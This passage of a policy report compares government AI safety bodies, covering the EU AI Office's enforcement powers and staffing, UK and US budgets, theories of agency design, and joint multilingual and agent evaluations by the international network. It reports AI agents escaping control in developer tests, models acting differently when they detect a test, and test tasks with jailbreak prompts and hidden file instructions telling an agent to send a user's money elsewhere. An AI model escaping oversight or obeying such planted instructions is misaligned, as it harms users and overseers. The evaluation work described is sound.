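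The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the subjects: how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

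In early December, unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case may also show where the office's powers end. The Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market, and lawyers cited in the October coverage argued that the exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the office has weak powers at the stage when many of the most dangerous tests take place. A voluntary agreement can cover that stage explicitly, as those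 in Britain and the United States do, but only if the developer agrees.

### Too few people for the job

The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In a reply to the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On either count, the unit's staff is less than half the size of the UK institute's technical staff, even though the unit also has a law to enforce.

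The Commission wants to add about 40 contract posts to the two units during 2027. That would enlarge them by more than half, but the total would include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. The posts depend on the 2027 budget.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for these posts, shows the hiring conditions that come with an EU host. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two of the Union's official languages. They register in a general database of candidates and must pass a computer-based test before recruitment. The application deadline was 8 September for jobs that would open during 2027, a long wait for specialists with other offers. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Recruits join at a standard grade under the EU's general employment rules, and the call offers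 no separate pay scale for AI researchers.

The citizenship rule probably limits a testing team the most, because it excludes most people who have worked on frontier models in California or London. The specialists the office wants include people who can try to break a model's safeguards, study its inner workings or protect its weights from theft.

Slow procedures and grade-based pay make hiring harder, but the office has still attracted some technical people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and that the first person to join the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND.

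The Commission is also setting up secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It said in September that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The office will therefore depend partly on the companies' help to set up the environments in which it tests their models.

### The panel and hired evaluators

The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose tasks include helping to test models.

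The panel has a formal role in enforcement as well as an advisory one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, if a simple majority of the panel's members approves an alert about a model, the Commission can demand information, run an evaluation or request measures. Outside scientists can therefore raise a case that officials might prefer not to pursue, though the Commission still decides what to do.

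The Commission may also pay others to do the testing. It can choose evaluators through an open call, keep a standing list, buy the work under the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the panel directly. This lets a small unit bring in expertise it needs only occasionally, such as virology.

Independence is hard to secure because the companies that know most about testing frontier models often work for the developers. One example is Irregular, the testing partner whose faulty set-up gave Anthropic's models real internet access, according to KultureGeek. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared owners, staff or resources. Such ties do not automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if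 serious doubts arise later.

These evaluators are separate from the ones the Act requires developers to hire. Developers choose those themselves, so the office needs some capacity of its own to judge whether the evaluators' tests were any good.

### Testing and enforcement in one office

The main argument for joining the two tasks is that access no longer depends on companies' goodwill. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but it must answer a request for information like any other provider. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases offer some support, since both companies replied to formal requests after their voluntary documents had fallen short. This is good evidence that legal power makes companies answer questions, but there is no evidence yet that it gets the office access to models, because no company is publicly known to have provided such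 access under Article 92.

Experience with Anthropic's Mythos shows why the Commission wanted the power to compel access. Before August 2026, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports DG Connect, access to the model. When a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models, Virkkunen replied that access would become mandatory in August, where necessary. The US centre and the UK institute had tested Mythos without such a power, but other bodies may not be able to count on the same cooperation.

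A regulator also needs more than access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and need not disclose these as decisions. A tester could have a model's weights and still not know why its developer stopped looking for a particular danger. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Uuk describes an open letter arguing that the EU needs the capacity to check developers' own claims about computing power and test results.

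Critics of the combined model expect companies to disclose less to a body that can punish them. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen says OpenAI and Anthropic did so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also told journalists the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies may have been holding back, but Virkkunen's explanation was that they sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The evidence doesn't show which explanation matters more, and there is no comparable record from before August to show whether disclosure has changed.

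The implementing regulation gives companies a reason to be cautious about volunteering documents, which may end up in the file of a case against another company. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full, under strict confidentiality terms. A developer that helps the office understand a rival's failure might therefore expose its own methods to people the rival has hired. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but a developer deciding whether to help cannot be sure that it will.

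Foreign safety bodies could have a similar worry. If the UK institute learned of a weakness from a developer in confidence and passed it to Brussels, the Commission might want to use the finding to prove an infringement, as the regulation allows. The developer could then become more guarded with the British testers. This is plausible, but the public record from the office's first months does not show whether partners behave this way, and those who hold back rarely announce it.

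The evidence for the objection that legal procedure slows research is mixed. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, and by December the Commission was still reading answers about it. The law did not require that pace, since the office could have begun an evaluation without opening a case. Possible reasons for the delay include a shortage of staff, caution about a first case, the dispute over the research exemption, and politics. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million in July, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably anger him again.

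Procedure also takes up researchers' time. According to the recruitment call, technology specialists design and run evaluations, but they also investigate infringements in case teams, deal with companies and contribute to policy. Checking whether a company's reply is complete, for example, leaves an engineer less time to work out why a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models because it has so few people for enforcement. That would help the casework, but the same small group of specialists would still be responsible for both the cases and the research.

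## Whether placement explains the differences

The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers and about 40 people in its safety unit, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but no such powers. This comparison alone can't show how much the host matters, because the two bodies also differ in their founders, their budgets and the laws behind them.

The claim that placement explains such differences rests on five premises:

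- A body can do only what the law allows its host to do, so the host limits its mandate.
- The host's pay and hiring rules determine which experts the body can recruit.
- The body lives on a share of the host's budget, so a poor host means a small body.
- The reporting line determines who hears the body's findings, and therefore how much influence it has.
- Staff pick up the host's habits, which steer what they work on.

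Suppose the British government moved the institute's researchers to the National Physical Laboratory and changed nothing else. If all five premises hold, within a few years the researchers would write more about measurement error, meet ministers less often and probably hire under different rules. If none holds, the move would change only where they work. Some premises could also hold without the others.

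### What theories of agency design predict

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether placement affects how agencies behave, mostly with evidence from the United States. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, conclude that the choice of structure can affect how regulators behave and perform, down to individual employees. They call the arrangements that connect an agency to its political overseers "vertical structure", which includes what this report calls the reporting line. But politicians choose these arrangements for their own reasons, and three well-known books and essays draw different conclusions from that.

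Terry Moe's 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* treats an agency's design as the result of a political fight. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, quotes his view that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". The interest groups that win know they may lose the next election, so they ask for detailed laws, professional staff, few political appointees and a safe location in government, even where a looser design would work better. The losers usually get something too, and they want procedures that slow the agency down and let politicians interfere with it. Presidents then add their own controls. One of Moe's examples is the federal workplace safety agency. Labour burdened it with rules to force it to act, and business burdened it with a fragmented structure.

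On this theory, politics determines an AI safety body's host before the host can affect anything. The US centre partly fits the theory. Its supporters in Congress want to give it a statutory basis, and the White House has added a second line of command. But the executive branch created the centre without a vote, so opponents had no chance to weaken it when it was founded. Moe also thought that choices made at an agency's founding last longer than later ones. The British and American governments have since changed their bodies' names and aims, and Britain has also changed the host, but neither has reversed its original decision to give the body no power over companies.

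Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, examines insulation, meaning structures that make it hard for politicians, especially presidents, to change an agency's direction. If he is right, a body established by a minister's decision should be easier to redirect than one established by statute. The British and American changes of 2025 fit this expectation, since a minister could make each of them without the legislature's approval. South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, but the law has been in force for less than a year, and no minister is known to have tried to redirect the institute.

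Insulation may also not last. *Adverse consequences of the politics of agency design for presidential management* (2019) questions the common assumption that it does, and points out that the United States closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. A statute would also protect the UK institute less than the US centre, because a British government with a majority can usually repeal a law it dislikes, while repeal in the US requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and normally the president.

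Carpenter (2020), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, gives more weight to reputation. He studied American executive departments between 1862 and 1928 and asked why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make new policy on their own while the Interior Department did not. He argues that middle-ranking officials in the successful departments became known, among groups with little else in common, for providing a useful service that nobody else could. Politicians then found it politically damaging to ignore these officials.

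This theory fits the UK institute well. Developers credit its findings in their system cards, governments of both main parties have funded it, and the technology industry lobbied for it to get more money. The US centre has supporters in both parties and at OpenAI, but the reported halt to its assessments removed its most visible way of showing outsiders what it can do. On Carpenter's account, that should eventually weaken its political protection. But the departments he studied had decades to earn their reputations, and no AI safety body is much more than three years old.

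### Money and staff, body by body

Governments' figures for the size of these bodies are hard to compare. In the table, annual money is what a body may spend in one financial year, or the yearly average where only a multi-year total exists. Technical staff are researchers and engineers who build tests, run them or study models. Total staff also includes people in policy, operations and management.

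The figures for the UK's AI Security Institute come from the institute itself, which counts its technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. The British total of about 200 is the Japanese government's estimate. The figure for the EU's start-up money comes from CFG, and the 2024 American headcount comes from Araujo and colleagues.

| Body | Annual money | Technical staff | Total staff |
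|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million in 2025–26; £60 million in 2026–27, before any of the new £120 million | More than 100 (mid-2026) | About 200 (late 2025) |
| US centre | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with a loan | Not known | About a dozen (October 2024); less than a third of the UK total (mid-2026) |
| EU AI Office | Not known; €46.5 million to set up (2024) | Most of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit (2026) | 145 (July 2026) |
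| Japanese institute | ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2025, as a one-off; ¥380 million a year earlier | Not known | 31, some of them part-time (April 2026) |
| Australian institute | A$3.5 million in 2025–26; average of about A$7.5 million over four years | Not known | Not known |
| Canadian institute | Average of C$10 million over five years | Not known | Not known |
| Singaporean institute | Not known; S$50 million research grant for several years (2022) | Not known | Not known |
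| French, South Korean, Indian and Chinese bodies | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Most of the gaps are in the rows for research hosts and distributed bodies. These bodies borrow staff paid by other organisations, so a low or missing figure doesn't mean they do little work. The EU total overstates the amount of safety work because it includes lawyers and officials who promote AI.

The Japanese row shows a very large rise in funding and a small staff. Part of the one-off ¥8.8 billion will pay for work elsewhere, so dividing it by the 31 staff would overstate how much Japan spends on each employee.

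### How many times larger is the British budget?

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets vary. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, while AP puts it at about eight times. Both ratios are defensible because they start from different budget figures.

To compare them, the pounds have to become dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the £120 million in the October Budget as $161 million, which makes a pound worth about $1.34. At that rate £66 million is about $88.6 million and £60 million is $80.5 million. Dividing each by the two American figures gives four ratios:

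| UK institute's annual budget | Divided by $10 million (appropriation) | Divided by $15 million (with the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025–26) | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| £60 million (2026–27) | 8.1 | 5.4 |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches a British budget of £66 million and American funding of $15 million. AP's "one-eighth" matches £60 million and $10 million. Neither outlet shows its calculation, but these figures fit closely enough to explain the disagreement. Leaving out the loan reduces the American figure to $10 million and raises the ratio from 5.9 to 8.9. Using the slightly smaller British budget for 2026–27 then lowers the ratio to 8.1.

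The ratio of six, which counts the loan, better reflects what each body could spend in 2026, because the centre can use the loan to pay for engineers and computers. The ratio of eight excludes the loan and is a better measure of political commitment, since the loan covers only two years and Congress did not appropriate it to the centre. NIST's budget documents give the 2026 sum as $11 million rather than $10 million, which lowers the ratio for 2026–27 from 8.1 to 7.3.

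Over four years, the UK institute's funding is about eight times the US centre's. An opinion article in Mint mentions the £240 million that the UK institute received in 2025, its annual budget of about £66 million, and the US centre's $10 million a year. The £240 million covers four years, during which the US centre would receive $40 million at its present rate. Dividing the four-year British total, converted to dollars, by the one-year American figure mixes periods and gives a ratio of 32.

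The gap could soon narrow or widen. If Congress gave the centre the $28 million that the administration requested, £60 million would be less than three times as much. The extra British money would widen the gap again, but how much depends on how many years the money has to last.

The two bodies differ less in staff than in budget. The UK institute has about six times the money and, by Transformer's count, more than three times as many people, so it spends at most about twice as much per employee. Higher pay, computing and the research it funds elsewhere may each explain part of this gap. The US centre also gets help from NIST's other laboratories and the agencies in the TRAINS taskforce, which is not counted in its own budget. The true difference in resources is therefore probably somewhat smaller than six to one, but it is still large.

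### Pairs that hold something constant

Comparing two bodies with the same kind of host, or one body under two hosts, rules out only some of the other explanations, because there are too few cases and they differ in too many ways.

Until July 2026 Britain and Australia both housed their institutes in ministries for science and industry, yet the British institute's budget was about 16 times the Australian one's annual average. The type of host therefore can't explain the gap. A shortage of Australian money doesn't seem to explain it either, because the government found A$233 million over two years for a package that included support for its national science agency. That was nearly eight times what it gave the institute over four years. The comparison does support the premise about hiring rules, since the British institute obtained exceptions to the normal procedure and the Australian one is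 not known to have sought any.

South Korea and Singapore both chose research hosts, but the two institutes do different work. The Korean one has tasks set by statute and works with a consortium of companies, while the Singaporean one researches subjects such as tracing AI-generated content. The category "research host" is too broad to predict this difference, but the particular host may explain more of it. Singapore's centre had studied digital trust, a subject close to content tracing, for two years before the government gave it the new role, and Korea's research institute already worked with electronics and telecommunications companies. This is some evidence that hosts keep their earlier habits, although the Korean statute could explain the difference just as well.

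The UK institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of placement. The government was dissolving the department that housed the institute and had to put it somewhere, so the move was not simply a reward for good work or a sign of new ambition for AI safety. The institute kept its remit and is not known to have lost many staff. It then received more money, but so did several other security bodies after an alarming summer and autumn, so the new host may not explain the increase.

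The transfer also left much unchanged. Both hosts are government departments that employ civil servants, and neither gave the institute a legal personality or powers over companies. The move could therefore mainly test the effect of a new reporting line, but the institute already had a route to the prime minister through Jade Leung. In August, after the move, the AI Security Institute advertised "direct lines to No. 10" to recruits in *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). Such access may help with hiring as well as influence, since an engineer who could earn more at a developer might accept a lower salary to brief decision-makers.

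Bodies that kept the same host while the politicians above them changed are also useful evidence. The US centre remained in NIST when Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role was "more or less the same". Lutnick had changed the stated aims far more than the daily work. NIST's habits may have kept the work stable, or the new administration may have wanted most of the same tests for national security reasons and would have kept them wherever the centre was housed.

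Japan's institute also stayed in its agency, and its funding rose about 23-fold in a year because the government wanted it to be larger. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that the host does not determine a body's budget.

### The objection that governments choose the host

Critics of the causal claim can argue that a government's aims determine both where it puts its AI safety body and how strong that body is. A government that wants a strong body will look for a prominent host, pay for good people and make exceptions to its rules for them. A government that mainly wants someone to send to international meetings will add a small team to an existing organisation. Stronger bodies will then have stronger hosts even if hosts have no effect.

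The British case shows how this could happen. Rishi Sunak's taskforce had £100 million and direct access to him about seven months before the institute existed. So the money, the political backing and much of the purpose came before the decision about where to put the institute within DSIT. Under Moe's theory, the same should happen in the United States, though with more bargaining.

At least three factors could be the hidden cause. National wealth is the weakest candidate, because the United States has a far larger economy than Britain but gives its centre much less money. Japan is also rich, but its institute had only ¥380 million the year before the government decided to expand it.

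The presence of AI companies does not explain the size of a testing body any better. AP points out that Britain is far less known for its frontier technologies than the United States, yet it has the larger testing body. A government may even keep its testing body small if it fears that official tests will slow down domestic companies. Those companies could still matter in other ways. For instance, a developer may find it natural to work with testers in its own country, or a government may care more about dangerous models when they are built nearby.

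Political sponsorship is by far the strongest candidate explanation. It fits Britain under Sunak and Japan under Sanae Takaichi, and its absence fits Australia's cautious start. But it is hard to measure independently. If we infer a leader's commitment from the size of the budget, using that commitment to explain the budget is circular. Public promises made before the money arrived are better evidence, and Sunak made such promises. For most of the other bodies, there is too little record of who wanted what, and when.

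### What remains of the claim

A host's rules limit even the ambitious sponsors who chose it, which is the best reply to the objection. If ambition explained everything, the Japanese institute's staff should have grown with its budget. Takaichi asked for 200 people, but the timetable reaches only 100 by fiscal 2028, and the institute blames limits on public pay for some of its trouble recruiting. A worldwide shortage of specialists would slow hiring at any host, so the agency doesn't account for all of the delay. But the British institute hired more than 100 technical staff despite the same shortage, helped by exceptions it had to negotiate.

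Some governments also hardly chose a host, because they gave the AI safety role to an existing body. Singapore used a centre it had founded for other research, and the European Commission used an office designed around the AI Act. An ambition for AI safety can't have determined the original design of such bodies, although it may have influenced the decision to use them.

The premise about hiring holds up best, although a host's rules matter most when nobody senior is willing to seek an exception. Those rules also differ among hosts of the same type. NIST is a federal agency with ordinary public-sector constraints, yet Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named Paul Christiano, the founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety in April 2024. By CFG's count, that was 74 days into the centre's setup, whereas the EU AI Office took about 18 months to fill the equivalent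 post. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists four other senior appointments made at the same time, including a political scientist from Stanford and a former White House official. These appointments are good evidence that a standards agency can attract a few leading people, but not that it can hire a hundred engineers.

The host's legal powers limit a body's authority but don't determine its aims. No minister can give a body inside NIST the power to fine a developer, because NIST doesn't have that power itself. A legislature can add such a power wherever the body sits, as the EU did for the Commission. Within those limits, ministers in London and Washington could rewrite their bodies' aims without changing the host or asking for a new law, because no statute fixed those aims.

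The premise about budgets has the least support. Japan increased its body's budget without moving it to a new host, and the American administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's funding while cutting funding for the rest of NIST's laboratories. A wealthy host can more easily fund a body quietly from its own budget, as DSIT could, but a government that wants to spend more can do so wherever the body is housed.

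The reporting line gives a body access, but what officials do with that access depends on other factors. The US centre's tests seem to have had little influence, even though the centre belonged to the department that formally restricted Anthropic's models. Transformer credits the UK institute with more influence across government, citing mostly personal and working ties. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Ministers can create such ties under almost any host, though this is probably easier when the staff already work inside government.

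The host agency's culture seems to affect a safety body's methods more than its priorities. Lutnick could tell the US centre to assess Chinese models, and Peter Kyle could tell the UK institute to stop working on bias, but neither instruction settled how staff would design a test, how much uncertainty they would report or whether they would ask outsiders to comment on a draft. The US centre's guidance under its third name still reflects NIST's practice on such matters, and the Japanese institute's catalogue of attacks on AI shows the influence of its host agency's long work on software flaws.

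## Contributions to the international network

If a host shapes a body's methods more than its priorities, differences in method should show when several bodies test the same model together. AI safety bodies have run three such tests through the Network, a forum of nine countries and the European Union that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network has no power over developers or its own members, so each member contributes what its government allows and its staff can manage.

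### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network's founding document is the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments signed at the May 2024 summit. They committed to the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, but as CFG pointed out, each government could decide what that meant and how its institute should work.

Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not included as members. In September, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and secretary of state Antony Blinken announced that the final member would instead be Kenya, which had not signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank's briefing.

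The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on the first. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. That wording covered Australia, which announced its institute a year later, and France, which launched INESIA two months after the meeting.

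The members have since met several times alongside machine-learning conferences. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American bodies had done with their own names earlier that year. The ten members stayed the same, and the new name suited their existing work, because all three joint tests had been mainly about method.

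### A pilot and a test in ten languages

The United States, the UK and Singapore ran the pilot just before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presents the exercise as a proof of concept in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the members' roles, based on the published records of all three exercises. It reports that the American institute ran one of the pilot's tests in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other members gave advice, but the pilot report doesn't name them, and there is no record of an African institution helping to analyse the results.

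Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests, using a French benchmark among others. The larger part of the exercise concerned language, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

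The testers started with nearly 700 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The members translated these into more than 6,000 prompts. A third AI model then assessed whether each answer was safe and relevant, and human annotators checked the results.

The annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

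The AI judge was unreliable in several languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreements usually arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained that the hair needed its root. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it.

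Comparing results across languages was harder than translating the prompts. Canada's annotators judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there. Some languages had only a partial set of prompts and few annotators. The main results came from a single run, although repeated runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. The findings are good evidence that English tests alone can miss failures, but weak evidence for ranking languages that differ by a few points.

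### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents in two parts. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

For Singapore's part, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The members dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file to send the user's money to someone else. A third group required caution, for example when posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could cause real damage.

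The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. These rates are far below those for the chat prompts in the second exercise, but not every failure involved dangerous behavior, because the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for such reasons.

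The Canadian team found that the smaller model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The team also found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and concluded that the model was less able to carry out harmful instructions rather than more careful. They expect the model to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improves.

Translation caused some of the failures. The members translated about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool it referred to. The two AI judges did worse than the judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The less reliable judge came from a developer that claims support only for English. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

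Even the English baseline varies within the report. The Canadian chapter gives the larger model a pass rate of 57.1%, while the French chapter gives 60%. The report advises against reading much into differences of a few points.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time to see how each affected the results. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the limit on the text they could process and produce was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). Most other changes also had little effect.

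Many attempts may have failed because of the test environment. The analysts found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the agent's ten attempts to fail. The report is also inconsistent about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In the analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models, so a reader who relied on it would adjust the wrong one.

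### What the members agreed in 2026

The Network turned some of these lessons into common principles. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
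- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and design tests to reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Some of these points follow from the joint tests. Reading transcripts, for example, lets an evaluator find a puzzle with the wrong file name. But few evaluators would object to points this general, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the members would interpret a difficult result the same way.

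The members left five harder questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be and had no agreed method for testing whole AI systems, which include tools and safeguards as well as a model.

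In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for evaluators outside both government and the AI companies. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers setting objectives, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping records that help evaluators find errors. It builds on existing publications, above all NIST's AI 800-2.

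Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to begin with the decision a test is meant to inform and to run quick checks before expensive ones. These are the members' own positions, not agreed rules. None of the three papers covers theories of harm or report templates. The Network plans to work next on guidance for testing AI agents.

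### Who supplied what

The table shows each member's main contributions. The last column follows Adan and colleagues' count and covers only work mentioned in the published reports, including smaller runs such as repeating another member's test. Hosts are listed as of 2025.

| Member | Host | Main contributions | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with IMDA as parent agency | Language and fraud tests; Moonshot testing software; guides for annotators | 3 |
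| United Kingdom | DSIT | Cybersecurity tests; Inspect testing software; statistical methods; coordination from December 2025 | 3 |
| Australia | Industry department | Repeat tests in Mandarin; cybersecurity tests; research agenda on AI-generated content, with Canada | 2 |
| United States | NIST | First chair; joint lead of the pilot; cybersecurity test code; AI 800-2 | 1 |
| Japan | IPA | Joint lead of the second exercise; translation; repeat tests in Japanese | 1 |
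| France | Four organisations within INESIA | Cybersecurity benchmark; alternative instructions for the AI judge | 1 |
| South Korea | ETRI | Tests of how model size and temperature affect agents; Korean annotation | 1 |
| European Union | European Commission | Cybersecurity tests | 1 |
| Canada | Industry department, with the NRC and CIFAR | Cantonese and Farsi; research agenda, with Australia | 0 |
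| Kenya | Unclear | Kiswahili; ten fraud tasks | 0 |

The type of host is a poor guide to a member's role. The UK and Australia both worked from ministries in 2025, but the UK led part of every exercise and Australia led none. Singapore and South Korea both used research hosts. Singapore designed and ran the main tests on language and fraud, while South Korea mostly annotated answers and tried variations. France and Canada both spread the work over several organisations, but only France ran models.

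An institute's size does not explain its role much better. The UK institute is large and led often, but Japan's helped lead the second exercise and a year later still had only about 30 staff. Australia, with help from outside researchers, ran models in both later exercises before it had an institute. National wealth does not explain which countries ran models either, since Canada is rich but, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs.

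Language skills predict which countries annotated the answers, but not which ones led the exercises. France, Japan, South Korea and Kenya each worked on a language spoken in their own country, and Canada used staff who knew Cantonese and Farsi. The UK led part of each of the three exercises but has no recorded language work.

Whether a body already had testing software is a better guide to which members led the exercises. Singapore and the UK each had a testing platform, and they were the only members to lead in all three. A body with its own platform can begin without waiting for partners to agree on one. But leading an exercise also gives a body a reason to improve its software and makes others more likely to use it, so the explanation is partly circular.

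Some members' contributions still reflect their particular hosts. NIST's main contribution in 2026 was a guidance document, the kind of work it has long done. Japan's institute helped lead the second exercise, which used a question set from the national informatics institute, one of its partners. ANSSI's place in INESIA may also explain why France had a cybersecurity benchmark to offer. The pattern is weaker for the European AI Office, whose legal powers had nothing to do with its role. It ran tests on open models in 2025, a year before it could demand access to any model.

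Official accounts differ on who led the third exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader. Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK, and describe Japan's work only as translating, annotating and analysing. A leadership title agreed between governments may therefore be a poor guide to who did the testing.

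### Kenya, India and control over the tests

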